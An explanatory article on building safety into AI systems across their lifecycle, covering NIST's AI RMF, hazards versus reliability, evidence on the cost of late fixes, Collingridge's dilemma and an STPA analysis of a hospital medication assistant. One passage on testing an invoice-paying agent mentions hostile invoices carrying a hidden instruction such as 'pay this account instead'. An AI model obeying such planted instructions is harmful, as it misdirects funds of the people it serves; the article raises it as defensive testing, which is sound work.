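# Safety by design for AI: building safety in from planning to shutdown

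## What safety by design means for an AI system

Safety by design is the practice of making safety a requirement of a system from the first planning decisions onward, so that its builders remove or limit dangers before the system is built and run. The alternative is to build the system first and add checks, filters and warnings afterwards. For AI, a short and useful statement of the idea appears in Section 3.2 of the AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*), which covers safety in less than a page. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published the framework in January 2023 as a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The guide is voluntary, and any legal duties come from elsewhere.

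NIST, following an international standard, defines a safe AI system as one that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. It says safe operation improves with responsible design, development and deployment practices; clear information for deployers (the organisations that put a system to use); responsible decisions by deployers and end users; and documentation of risks that draws on real incidents. Considering safety throughout a system's life, "starting as early as possible with planning and design", can prevent failures or conditions that make the system dangerous. The practical approaches NIST names include rigorous simulation, testing in the domain of use, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut a system down, modify it or have a person intervene when it deviates from what its makers intended or expected.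 NIST points to transportation and healthcare as models for this work.

The claim about early planning is modest ("can prevent", not "will"), and NIST cites no study for it. It is an engineering judgement carried over from older fields, and whether it holds for AI is an empirical question. The definition also has a weakness, because a maker who sets the "defined conditions" narrowly enough can call almost any system safe.

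The 2023 wording still appears to be the current one. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a web edition that NIST has since updated. Safety is not on that list. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to leave the framework's core structure alone, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported. NIST put out a concept note in April 2026 for a companion profile on critical infrastructure, while NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page described version 1.0 as under revision and listed no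 version 2.0. The framework also kept its name and its link on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency last modified on 30 September 2026. (The odd title follows from an executive order: US agencies now have to write "super intelligence" for AI in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

### Hazards, failures and reliability

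Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in narrow senses, and the differences matter.

A hazard is a state of the system that, together with conditions in the world, can lead to harm. A failure occurs when a part, or the whole system, does not do what its specification requires. A system can be in a hazardous state even when nothing in it has failed. The operating domain is the set of conditions, users and tasks for which the designers made the system, and their safety claims hold only inside it. It is the practical form of NIST's "defined conditions". A safe state is the condition the system enters when it must stop, and designers choose it so that stopping does not itself cause harm. Cutting the power is enough for a paper shredder, but the safe state for a car in the fast lane is more like being stationary on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on.

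Suppose a car's cruise control has held exactly the speed the driver set on every trip for ten years. One morning the car runs into thick fog, and the cruise control holds 120 km/h there too. It is reliable and every component works to specification, but the car is in a hazardous state. Now suppose another car's cruise control fails to switch on one morning in three. It is unreliable and annoys the owner, but it endangers nobody.

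The engineering association IEEE likewise distinguishes reliability, which concerns whether a system performs its intended function, from safety, which concerns whether it causes unintended harm. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson (2012) writes that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She argues that safety belongs to the whole system and not to any component, so engineers have to control it at the system level. The essay *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by a reliability specialist with more than thirty years' experience, quotes Leveson's line and grants that either property can occur without the other, but holds that the two are still correlated in practice. That seems right for a lot of machinery, since brakes that fail often are also dangerous. But the correlation fails when the specification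 itself is wrong, as in the fog example.

NIST and Leveson can both be right, even though NIST's framework makes "valid and reliable" the base for all other qualities of a trustworthy system. NIST's claim is about trustworthiness, which takes more than safety. A cruise control that never switches on is safe, but nobody would call it trustworthy, because it is useless.

AI developers mostly report accuracy, which is closely related to reliability and measures how often the output is right on a set of test cases. A buyer can learn little from a high score about what happens when the output is wrong, or whether a right output was safe to act on.

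### Where the idea comes from

The engineering discipline behind safety by design is system safety, which developed in US Air Force and defence programmes. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), when NASA hired Jerome Lederer to head safety, he set up an extensive programme for space projects and patterned much of it on the military ones. Many of the same engineers and contractors worked on both. The same article reports that, as years passed without major new crewed spacecraft, reliability engineering and practices from different industries displaced many of NASA's system safety methods. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, treats system safety, industrial safety and reliability engineering as three separate approaches, and asks which properties of an industry make one more appropriate than another.

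Chemical engineers developed a similar idea independently. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. In the following years Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued that the industry relied too much on adding protective equipment to plants that held large stocks of dangerous material. His slogan was "what you don't have, can't leak". Kletz called a plant inherently safer if it had less to protect against, for example because it used a harmless solvent or kept an hour's supply of a toxic intermediate instead of a month's.

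Nuclear work offers an example of the same thinking. Too much fissile liquid in one place, or in a vessel of the wrong shape, can start a chain reaction. Managers can train operators to handle the liquid correctly and supervise them closely, or, as the essay *System safety* (2018) points out, designers can store it in containers that nobody can physically bring close together. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from the system safety group at MIT, makes the broader point that the most effective approaches eliminate hazards or make them much less likely, for example by substituting materials, cutting needless complexity or loosening the coupling between parts. Engineers have turned this preference for removing hazards over protecting against them into a formal ranking called the order of precedence.

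The phrase "safety by design" is also used in online child protection, where it means building social networks, games and chat services so that they expose children less to grooming and abuse. "Secure by design", a computer security term, means building software to withstand attackers from the start. This helps with safety but is not enough, since a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes.

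### Two systems from planning to retirement

The lifecycle of an AI system runs from planning and design through data and training, testing, release, operation and modification to retirement. In NIST's lifecycle diagram, risk management ideally starts at "plan and design". NIST says testers can start then too, by planning tests against the design requirements, and that ideally the people who verify a system are not those who build it. Each stage involves decisions that affect safety, many of which don't look like safety decisions at the time.

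For example, a driver-assistance system may steer within the lane and keep its distance from the car ahead while a human driver stays responsible. At the planning stage, the carmaker decides on the system's operating domain, which is where it may work. If the carmaker chooses motorways only, it can enforce that limit with a map or merely print it in the manual. At the data stage, engineers decide which road scenes to use to train the camera software, and whether to include night-time roadworks. Before testing, they decide whether to use professional test drivers who watch the road or ordinary people who start to look at their phones after twenty minutes. At release, the company decides how many cars will get the system, such as a few hundred or the whole fleet.

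Once the cars are on the road, safety depends heavily on how the system checks that the driver is paying attention. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel is cheap, but drivers can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. When a later update changes how hard the car brakes, the engineers must choose between repeating all the tests and repeating only those for braking. It is also easy to forget to plan for the system's retirement. When the company stops updating the map, it can switch the function off or leave it running on roads that have since changed.

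The other system is an AI agent built on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text how to produce text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans towards goals, adapts as it works through tasks of several steps, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. For an agent that handles a company's invoices, the first safety decision is what it is permitted to do. If it can prepare payments but not send them, it cannot empty the account, however badly it goes wrong. The report lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, sorted by stage, and the first is to limit permissions in this way, which it calls "least privilege".

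Training has two parts, and the developer makes safety decisions in both. In pretraining, the first and longest part, the developer trains the model on a large body of data, and one safety decision is which documents to leave out. Post-training is shorter and shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, what it refuses and when it asks questions. One safety decision here is what to reward. If the developer rewards only finished tasks, the model gets no credit for stopping to query an invoice that looks wrong.

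In testing, the company decides whether to include hostile invoices, in which an outsider has hidden an instruction such as "pay this account instead". At release, it can start with one department and small sums. In operation, it has to settle on a safe state, which is less obvious than for the car. If somebody halts the agent halfway through a batch of forty payments, the company needs to know whether the remaining twenty should go out or wait, and whether anyone should recall the first twenty. When the developer replaces the underlying model with a newer one, the company must decide whether its old test results still apply. At shutdown, someone has to cancel the agent's passwords, because a forgotten agent that still has access to a bank account is a hazard in the sense given above, even if nothing is broken.

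Casper and Mindermann report that the practices and evidence behind their ten principles vary considerably in maturity, and that those for groups of interacting agents are among the least settled.

### Why learned systems are harder

Engineers specified the behaviour of older machines. For example, one engineer set the pressure at which a relief valve opens, and another can read the figure and check it. In a learned system, developers choose the data, the structure of the network and a measure of success, and training then adjusts up to billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Because nobody wrote the rules the system follows, developers find out how it behaves largely by testing it.

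This disrupts the usual way of checking a system. Engineers verify a finished system against a specification and validate it against what people need. Casper and Mindermann phrase these checks as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Verification requires a specification, and no one has a mathematical one for "pedestrian". *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, explains that control engineers have traditionally defined a set of safe states, then guaranteed that the system never leaves it under normal conditions. It is hard to prove this for a neural network that steers from camera images. Formal verification scales badly to large networks and often can't handle properties that concern meaning. Testing and simulation do scale, but they give no guarantee.

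Alur and colleagues want safety to become a "first-class design objective" in learning algorithms, where the key requirement has traditionally been accuracy. They name three ways to do this without settling on one. Safety can be a loss term, which is a penalty weighed against accuracy during training, a constraint that any acceptable solution must respect, or an architectural choice about how the parts fit together. With a penalty, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh a small increase in danger. A payment limit in ordinary code outside the model, which is an architectural choice, applies whatever the model has learned, provided that the model cannot bypass it. Designers can therefore still specify some behaviour directly, but only what they can state in advance.

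NIST's appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software lists several risks. Changes during training, intended or not, may fundamentally alter a system's performance. Data can become outdated for the setting where the system is used. Failures caused by the emergent properties of large pretrained models are harder to predict, and developers may struggle even to determine what to test.

General-purpose models add a further problem because they have no closed list of uses. The planners of the driver-assistance system can limit it to motorways and work through what might go wrong there. The same language model may draft a school essay, answer a question about a drug dose and run the invoice agent, all in the same minute. Safety depends on the setting, as the workshop's participants agreed. For example, a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but a more serious problem in the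 home of a person who needs assistance. A safety claim about a model is therefore incomplete without a setting.

It also means that no single company plans the whole system. The carmaker controls nearly every stage of its system's life, but with the invoice agent, one company trains the model, perhaps another builds the agent, and a third uses it. NIST observes that developers often lack information about how others may use their system. The company using the invoice agent knows exactly how it will be used, but its "planning and design" starts after another company has finished training the model.

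## Why the timing of a safety decision matters

NIST's sentence about planning early contains at least five claims, and some could be true while others are false. For instance, even if late fixes cost no more than early ones, a company could still have good reason to act early, because people get hurt before a late fix arrives.

### Five separate claims

The most basic claim is that early decisions fix which hazards can exist, as when the planners of the invoice agent withhold the power to send payments. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, made such a choice for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Their AI aid uses sensor readings to forecast where leaking gas will collect, so that operators can step in early. Conventional logic, without the AI, triggers the emergency shutdown when the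 hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air. A wrong forecast may therefore cause an unnecessary intervention, but it can't stop the shutdown from working. The team measured the accuracy of the forecasts on data from a test channel, but the shutdown's independence follows from the layout and hasn't been measured on a ship. Supporting the claim in general would take accident records that trace each cause to the stage where it arose, and ideally pairs of similar systems with and without the early choice.

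Later parts of a system also come to depend on earlier ones. McConnell (2001), a writer on software practice, points out that design, code, test cases and documentation all depend on the requirements, which state what the system must do. This holds whether a team builds everything at once or in many small releases. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) quotes McConnell's example of one changed sentence in the requirements forcing changes to hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests. This dependence is easy to measure by counting what else has to change when an early decision changes. But the count doesn't show how much work the changes take, since a team with good tools may make a hundred small changes in an afternoon.

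The claim that late fixes cost more is therefore separate from the others, and researchers have studied it more. Supporting it requires figures for the cost of correcting the same kind of error at different stages.

Another claim is that late fixes are weaker. By the time engineers discover a hazard, removing it may require rebuilding the system, so they add an alarm, a filter or a warning, and the hazard remains. Testing this claim would require comparing the harm from hazards that designers removed with the harm from similar hazards that they only guarded against. Guards can be effective. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the successes of risk management, although an airliner can still crash and a reactor core can still melt. It attributes this success to several redundant layers of protection in equipment,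 procedures and training. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, public exposure to radiation was so low that the projected number of deaths is zero. But engineers built much of this protection into the plants themselves, so the record is little evidence of how well a filter added late in development would work.

The remaining claim is that schedule pressure is greatest just before release. By then the company has spent most of its budget and promised customers a date, and each week of delay keeps a lot of people waiting. Acting on a hazard found then requires a much bigger sacrifice than acting on one found during planning two years earlier. Checking this claim would take dated records of safety decisions, including the bad ones, which few companies would want to publish. None of the studies discussed below measured it. It seems plausible, but it deserves less confidence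 than claims supported by data.

### What late fixes cost

The best-known figures for hardware come from a NASA paper, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004). It sets the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements phase at 1 unit. It estimates that fixing the same error costs 3 to 8 units in the design phase, 7 to 16 during manufacturing, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation.

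These figures are for systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. The team added up costs from the bottom, broke down a project's total cost, and worked from the top down on a hypothetical project, so at least some of the figures don't come from a real one. The top of the range for operation is also more than fifty times the bottom. For these reasons, the direction of the result is much more believable than any single multiplier.

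Software engineers have repeated similar numbers for decades. McConnell's *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs* reports a finding by Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio that when a team leaves an early error until late in the project, the correction is 50 to 200 times as expensive as a prompt one would have been. Menzies and colleagues looked for the data behind such statements and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related work. The book drew on large 1970s systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and the original data points are not available.

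They also checked a table in the NASA paper that lists nine sets of figures attributed to earlier studies. Only one, from Boehm's book, rests on real project data. Four are fictitious examples, one is a pen-and-paper exercise, one extrapolates from defect counts in a single project, and two have no traceable source. This reflects poorly on the literature, but it doesn't refute NASA's own estimates, which Menzies and colleagues count among the nine sources they found that draw on real projects.

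Their own study covered 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time to the minute and record the phases where each defect arose and was removed. The full database had 47,376 defect logs. The researchers grouped defects by the phase where they arose, then compared how long they took to fix depending on when the team caught them. Defects from before development began took a median of 10 minutes to fix at design inspection and 11 minutes in system testing. For requirements defects, the median was 13 minutes at requirements review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The only increase that passed their statistical tests was for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix at requirements review and 24 in unit testing, when developers test individual pieces of code.

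The table compares NASA's cost estimates for a requirements error with the logged times for requirements defects, each as a multiple of the figure at the requirements stage.

| Stage of the fix | Stecklein and colleagues | Menzies and colleagues (median time) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Manufacturing, or coding and unit tests | 7–16 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Integration and system tests | 21–78 | 1.9–2.5 |
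| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | no data |

Menzies and colleagues report no evidence for the effect. That is fair under their strict definition, which requires resolving an issue in a later phase to take more effort than in all the earlier phases combined. A steady rise of 50% would not qualify, though a project manager might well care about it. Their data may show such a rise. In all four groups of defects with enough cases from integration testing, the median fix took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long there as at the earliest stage. The times vary so much within each group that this could be chance, but a fifty-fold increase would still have been hard to miss.

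### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is that hardware is harder to fix than software. Nobody can easily replace a bracket on a satellite in orbit, while a web company can release corrected software the same day. Most of the 171 projects were also small. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six, so errors had little time to become entrenched. Boehm himself reported a flatter cost curve for small projects.

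The two groups also counted different errors. Stecklein and colleagues followed a requirements error, which can lead the whole team to build the wrong thing. The software logs include every defect that escaped the phase where it arose, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Menzies and colleagues did not account for severity. They mention NASA data in which certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late, which is about as flat as their own result.

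Selection also affects comparisons between early and late fixes. NASA's estimators could estimate what the same error would cost at each stage, but in real logs, a team fixes each defect only once. The defects it fixes late are the ones that earlier reviews missed, and these may differ from the rest. They may be subtler, or so trivial that nobody bothered to look for them.

The software data also stop before delivery, so they don't cover operation, where NASA's figures are largest. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported increases of 40 to 100 times even before delivery, so the missing data can't explain the whole gap. That seems right, and it means the old multipliers don't hold for ordinary modern software, at least for teams that work in this way.

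The qualification about teams matters because these teams were unusually careful. They reviewed their own work against checklists, inspected each other's, and removed 44% of defects before coding began. (Two of the paper's four authors worked for the institute that developed the method, as the paper discloses.) Similarly, in an older project, a million-line missile defence system, design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to code and tests. Boehm attributed this to a process that removed architectural risks early. If that is the reason, late changes stay manageable partly because of good early work, and a manager who cites such results to justify skipping that work may find that late changes take much more effort.

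Menzies and colleagues offer other explanations, which they regard as untested. The effect may have been limited to the punch-card era, or it may appear only in some projects or only in very large systems. Modern tools and methods that make it easier to revise old code may also have reduced it. They say they have no evidence either way about high-assurance software, where safety matters most.

Some parts of an AI system are much easier to change than others. Changing the invoice agent's payment limit or written instructions takes minutes, while repeating its model's pretraining is closer to rebuilding the satellite. Experiments that compare early and late interventions in training are better evidence about models than either analogy.

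### Where control-system failures began

Cost of repair is only a stand-in for what matters, which is whether early mistakes lead to dangerous events. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, looked at this more directly. It analysed 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed, and sorted them by the phase in which the primary cause arose. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, gives the breakdown in percentages, which correspond to these numbers of incidents:

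| Phase of the primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |

In some of the specification cases, nobody had done enough hazard analysis of the equipment under control. In others, the engineers had not worked out what a critical failure of the control system would mean for the specification. Brazendale, who worked at HSE, argues that if the specification is wrong, no amount of testing at the end will find the problem. Testers compare a system with its specification, so the cruise control in the fog would pass its tests.

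However, the incident that accompanies this argument doesn't quite fit it. At a chemical plant, a gas valve opened by itself, a vent line burst and noxious gas escaped. Investigators found that someone had left out a ground connection, so an electronic card responded to commands meant for a different card. The fault affected two valves and had been there since the control system went into service six years earlier, but it showed up only when the plant was in one particular combination of states. HSE classed this as a failure of installation and commissioning. A pre-delivery inspection had missed the omission, and a more thorough one might have caught it. The case does show that a fault from an early stage can stay hidden for years in a system that appears to work perfectly.

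Brazendale warns that 34 incidents are too few for statistical significance, but adds that other software studies also attribute most faults to specification errors. The incidents are probably not a random sample either. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), the second edition of the booklet that contains the analysis, describes its main purpose as raising awareness through real cases in which obvious defects could have been prevented. Also, in hindsight almost any accident looks like a gap in the specification, because someone could have written down that it must not happen. HSE left the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition and considers its lessons still valid. That is the judgement of experienced people, but it is not based on any new incidents added to the analysis.

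Of the 34 incidents, 20 had their primary cause in specification, design or implementation, before anyone installed the system. This is decent support for the claim that early decisions determine which hazards can exist. But another 12 incidents began in operation, maintenance or later changes, and a perfect plan would not have prevented all of those. Changes alone account for seven, more than design and implementation, so a company that analyses hazards carefully at the start but updates its system carelessly leaves a good part of the problem unaddressed.

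### Comparing an early safeguard with a late fix

Even if early mistakes are common, it doesn't follow that every early safeguard is worth its price. Some arithmetic helps here.

Suppose the carmaker from the earlier example must decide whether to add a camera that checks where the driver is looking. The possible hazard is that drivers will keep their hands on the wheel and stop watching the road. Putting the camera into the design now costs €4 million. If the carmaker leaves it out and the hazard turns out to be real, it will have to recall the cars and fit cameras for €30 million, and the crashes that happen before anyone spots the pattern will do €50 million of harm. The engineers put the chance that the hazard is real at 10%. (These are made-up figures.)

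Acting now costs €4 million whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the hazard isn't real and €80 million if it is, so its expected cost is 10% of €80 million, or €8 million. Acting early is the better bet. In general, with *E* for the cost of the early safeguard, *L* for the cost of the late fix, *H* for the harm before discovery and *p* for the chance that the hazard is real, it pays to act early when

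*E* < *p* × (*L* + *H*).

With these numbers the camera is worth it whenever the chance is above 5%.

Suppose Menzies and colleagues are right about this product and the late fix costs no more than the early one, €4 million. Waiting then has an expected cost of 10% of €54 million, or €5.4 million, which is still more than the cost of acting early. The case for early safeguards therefore doesn't depend only on the cost-escalation curve. When the hazard can injure people, the harm before discovery often matters more than the cost of the repair. When it can't, the choice depends on the curve. For a misaligned dashboard icon, where *H* is zero and *L* equals *E*, waiting is never the worse choice, because the company may never need the fix.

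The harm also falls largely on people other than the carmaker. If the company counts only its own recall costs, waiting has an expected cost of €3 million and looks cheaper than the camera. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the harm to the people in the crashes. This omission is a large part of the case for liability law and regulation.

Waiting can be the right choice even when the harm to everyone affected is counted. If the chance of the hazard is 3%, the expected cost of waiting is €2.4 million, and the €4 million would do more good elsewhere. A company that pays for a safeguard against every imaginable hazard will run out of money and attention before it gets to the likely ones.

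An early safeguard may be the wrong one, because designers know less at the start. The camera may not help, for example, if drivers look at the road but are thinking about something else. Suppose there is only a 40% chance that the camera deals with the problem. With the original 10% chance of the hazard, acting early costs €4 million plus a 6% chance of facing the €80 million anyway, an expected total of €8.8 million. Waiting has an expected cost of €8 million, so it is slightly better to wait and fix the right thing. Acting early can still be better if the late fix is less effective than the early one. If a recall leaves €40 million of further harm, the expected cost is €12 million for waiting and €11.2 million for acting early, which still carries the 6% chance of needing that recall.

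The best choice is often to delay the decision while continuing the safety work. If a €0.5 million study with ordinary drivers can reliably show whether the hazard is real, and the company runs it before the design is final, the expected cost is €0.5 million plus 10% of €4 million, or €0.9 million, which is far less than either alternative. A limited release has a similar benefit, because fewer cars are on the road when the problem appears. Waiting is a much better idea when the company can learn about the hazard while the fix is still cheap than when it learns from crashes.

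An average cost doesn't show how bad the worst case would be. A 10% chance of an €80 million bill has an expected cost of €8 million, but a company that could survive an €8 million bill may not survive one of €80 million. Similarly, a family that loses someone in a crash suffers the whole loss, however unlikely the crash was. For very large or irreversible harms, most people would pay more than the expected cost to avoid the worst case.

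### Collingridge's dilemma

The calculations above assumed that the probability of the hazard was known. The British scholar David Collingridge argued that, for new technologies, people lack this knowledge when it would be most useful. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) includes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

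The dilemma of control comes from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, its makers could still change almost anything, but too little is known about its social harms to justify controlling it. Later the harms are plain, but by then factories, habits, jobs and other technologies have grown up around it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe further obstacles he identified. Competitors can become so absorbed in improving one version of a technology that they stop exploring alternatives. Experts with a stake in an entrenched technology can avoid criticism of it. Technologies built in large units, with long lead times, high capital costs and special infrastructure, are slow and expensive to correct. Collingridge studied nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and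 the US space shuttle as examples.

A serious objection to safety by design is that its advice to decide early assumes somebody already knows what to decide. A team that commits to elaborate protection against the wrong hazard has spent its money and may also have made the system harder to change when the real hazard appears.

The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests it against some forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks. One group of risks proved fairly manageable even when the technology was new, because it caused harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel, and people already know what its exhaust gases do. Regulation usually lagged behind (there were millions of dirty cars before the clean-up began), but it caught up. According to the article, this counts as success only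 where the environment can tolerate the delay.

In aviation and nuclear power, the dilemma was milder because control was strong, even though knowledge was poor. Accidents in such complex systems are hard to predict, but relatively few, technically competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. These organisations could build in protection without knowing exactly which accident it would prevent.

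The hard cases involved newly discovered ways of doing harm. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. Risks have also been hard to manage when they depend mostly on how people respond to a technology, or when a technology is so loosely defined that its name covers many different activities. The article lists artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology among the loosely defined technologies. Rules for such a broad category can easily cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

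For AI, it helps to consider one use at a time. An invoice agent might pay the wrong account, but accountants have dealt with misdirected payments for centuries, so a payment limit or a second signature is a sensible early choice even if nobody understands the model. The effects of thousands of such agents from different companies negotiating with one another are far less familiar, and Collingridge's objection is strongest there.

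### Designing for later correction

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct if the choice proves wrong. According to Genus and Stirling, his advice included keeping several options open, preferring designs that still perform tolerably after a mistake, and keeping down the "control cost", his term for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail. He also wanted people to keep monitoring a technology after it became established and, more radically, to avoid decisions that they can't take in small steps.

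In the carmaker's sum, this means spending money early to reduce *L* and *H*, whatever the hazard turns out to be. Suppose that no study can settle in advance whether drivers will stop watching the road. For €1 million, the carmaker builds in a way to collect reports of near misses and to switch the function off in every car overnight. That cuts the cost of the later fix from €30 million to €5 million and the harm before discovery from €50 million to €10 million. The expected cost is now €1 million plus 10% of €15 million, or €2.5 million, compared with €4 million for the camera and €8 million for doing nothing. Unlike the camera, the reporting and the switch would also help with hazards that nobody has thought of.

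The hydrogen system shows how an early structural choice can provide this kind of freedom. Flehmig and colleagues note that the ISO and IEC guidance they followed would allow the forecasting aid's models to learn and change while in use, because the aid sits outside the safety function. If the same models controlled the emergency shutdown, every update would raise doubt about whether the shutdown still worked. Their design does not yet include the part that would carry out the updates, but the layout has room for it.

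Collingridge's advice has drawbacks. Many small, replaceable units can cost more to run than one large one, and Genus and Stirling describe the choice as a trade between flexibility and economies of scale. A carmaker that can switch off a function overnight has also created a switch that an intruder could use. Somebody also has to decide when to use it, and Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge says little about which affected people should have a say in such decisions, or how they could prevail against a powerful company.

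Correction also requires time between the first sign of trouble and serious harm. A carmaker may get that time because near misses usually come before deaths. If the first clear sign is the disaster itself, even an overnight change comes too late, so the designers have to remove or contain the hazard before release, using whatever knowledge they have.

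## Finding hazards at the planning stage and designing them out

Designers can remove a hazard before release only if they know about it. Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a planned system could cause harm. Engineers do it before they build the system and repeat it when the system changes. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out in four steps. It suits AI because it can find hazards that don't start with a broken part.

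Suppose that a hospital plans to use an assistant built on a language model. A doctor types a request in ordinary words. The assistant reads the patient's record, drafts a medication order and places it in the ordering system, which tells pharmacists and nurses what to give. (The hospital and its figures are invented, and a real analysis would need the people who work on its wards.)

### Losses, hazards and constraints

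The analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that someone with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. The hospital's two main losses are a patient's death or injury and a leak of private medical information. The analysts don't name causes yet, because a statement like "The assistant orders the wrong dose" is already a guess about how the harm happens and would steer the rest of the search.

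Next come the hazards, which should lie within the designers' control. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, engineers can't control the wind that carries radioactive material to a town, but they can control whether the plant releases any. The hospital can't decide how ill its patients are when they arrive, but it can control its orders and records:

- H1: An active order is wrong for the patient it names.
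- H2: A patient who needs a medicine has no active order for it.
- H3: Someone without permission can read a patient's record.

A wrong order is a hazard even though a nurse may notice it before it hurts anyone, because eventually nobody will notice one. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving the word "unsafe" out of them. A designer who reads "The assistant places an unsafe order" can't tell what to prevent.

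The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. H1 becomes "every active order must be right for its patient". They also add constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. If a wrong order becomes active, for example, staff must be able to find and stop it before the patient gets the medicine. The constraints don't specify solutions, such as pop-up messages or extra pharmacists, because choosing one this early can lead the analysts to overlook a better one.

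H1 and H2 pull against each other. An assistant that never orders anything never orders anything wrong, but its patients go without medicine.

### Drawing who controls what

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. In the hospital, a medicines committee sets the rules for doctors, and doctors instruct the assistant. The assistant places, changes and cancels orders, and nurses carry them out. The diagram shows commands running down the page, with laboratory results, nurses' notes and patients' complaints running back up.

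Every controller acts on a picture of the thing it controls, which the handbook calls its process model. A doctor's process model is a mental picture of the patient, while the assistant's is largely what the record contains when the assistant drafts the order. If the process model is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can still issue a harmful command.

Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw. Suppose a nurse notices at noon that a patient has stopped eating and tells the doctor in the corridor, but doesn't write it down until the end of her shift. The diagram will show that the assistant gets no information from the nurse until the evening, although it manages the patient's insulin all afternoon. Analysts can spot this before anyone has chosen a language model or written any code. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analysis can begin with one controller, one command and one controlled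 process, so the method works on designs that are still mostly undecided.

### Finding the unsafe actions

In the third step, the analysts look for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. The four possibilities are that the controller fails to give the command when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon.

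| Way | Unsafe action by the assistant | Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Doesn't order a patient's regular epilepsy medicine on admission | H2 | Every medicine taken before admission must have either an order or a doctor's decision to stop it |
| Wrongly given | Orders penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it | H1 | No penicillin order may become active unless staff have confirmed that the patient has no such allergy |
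| Wrongly given | Orders paracetamol for a patient who already gets it in a combined painkiller | H1 | The daily total of each ingredient, across all orders, must stay below its limit |
| Wrong time or order | Orders a blood thinner before the surgeon has confirmed that bleeding is under control | H1 | After surgery, the order must wait for the surgeon's recorded confirmation |
| Wrong duration | Keeps an order for mealtime insulin running after the patient has stopped eating | H1 | Each dose must wait until a nurse confirms that the patient is eating |

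Each entry needs to state the context in which the action is dangerous, because an order that saves one patient can kill another. Designers would not have included an action that was dangerous in every context.

Analysts ignore existing safeguards at this stage. A pharmacist might well catch the penicillin order, but it stays on the list because the pharmacist might be off sick. STPA is a worst-case method and assigns no probabilities, so it is harder to dismiss a danger with an optimistic estimate. However, this leaves the hospital with a long list. The hospital can use the links from actions to hazards to losses to rank the items by severity, but it has little guidance on how often each will occur.

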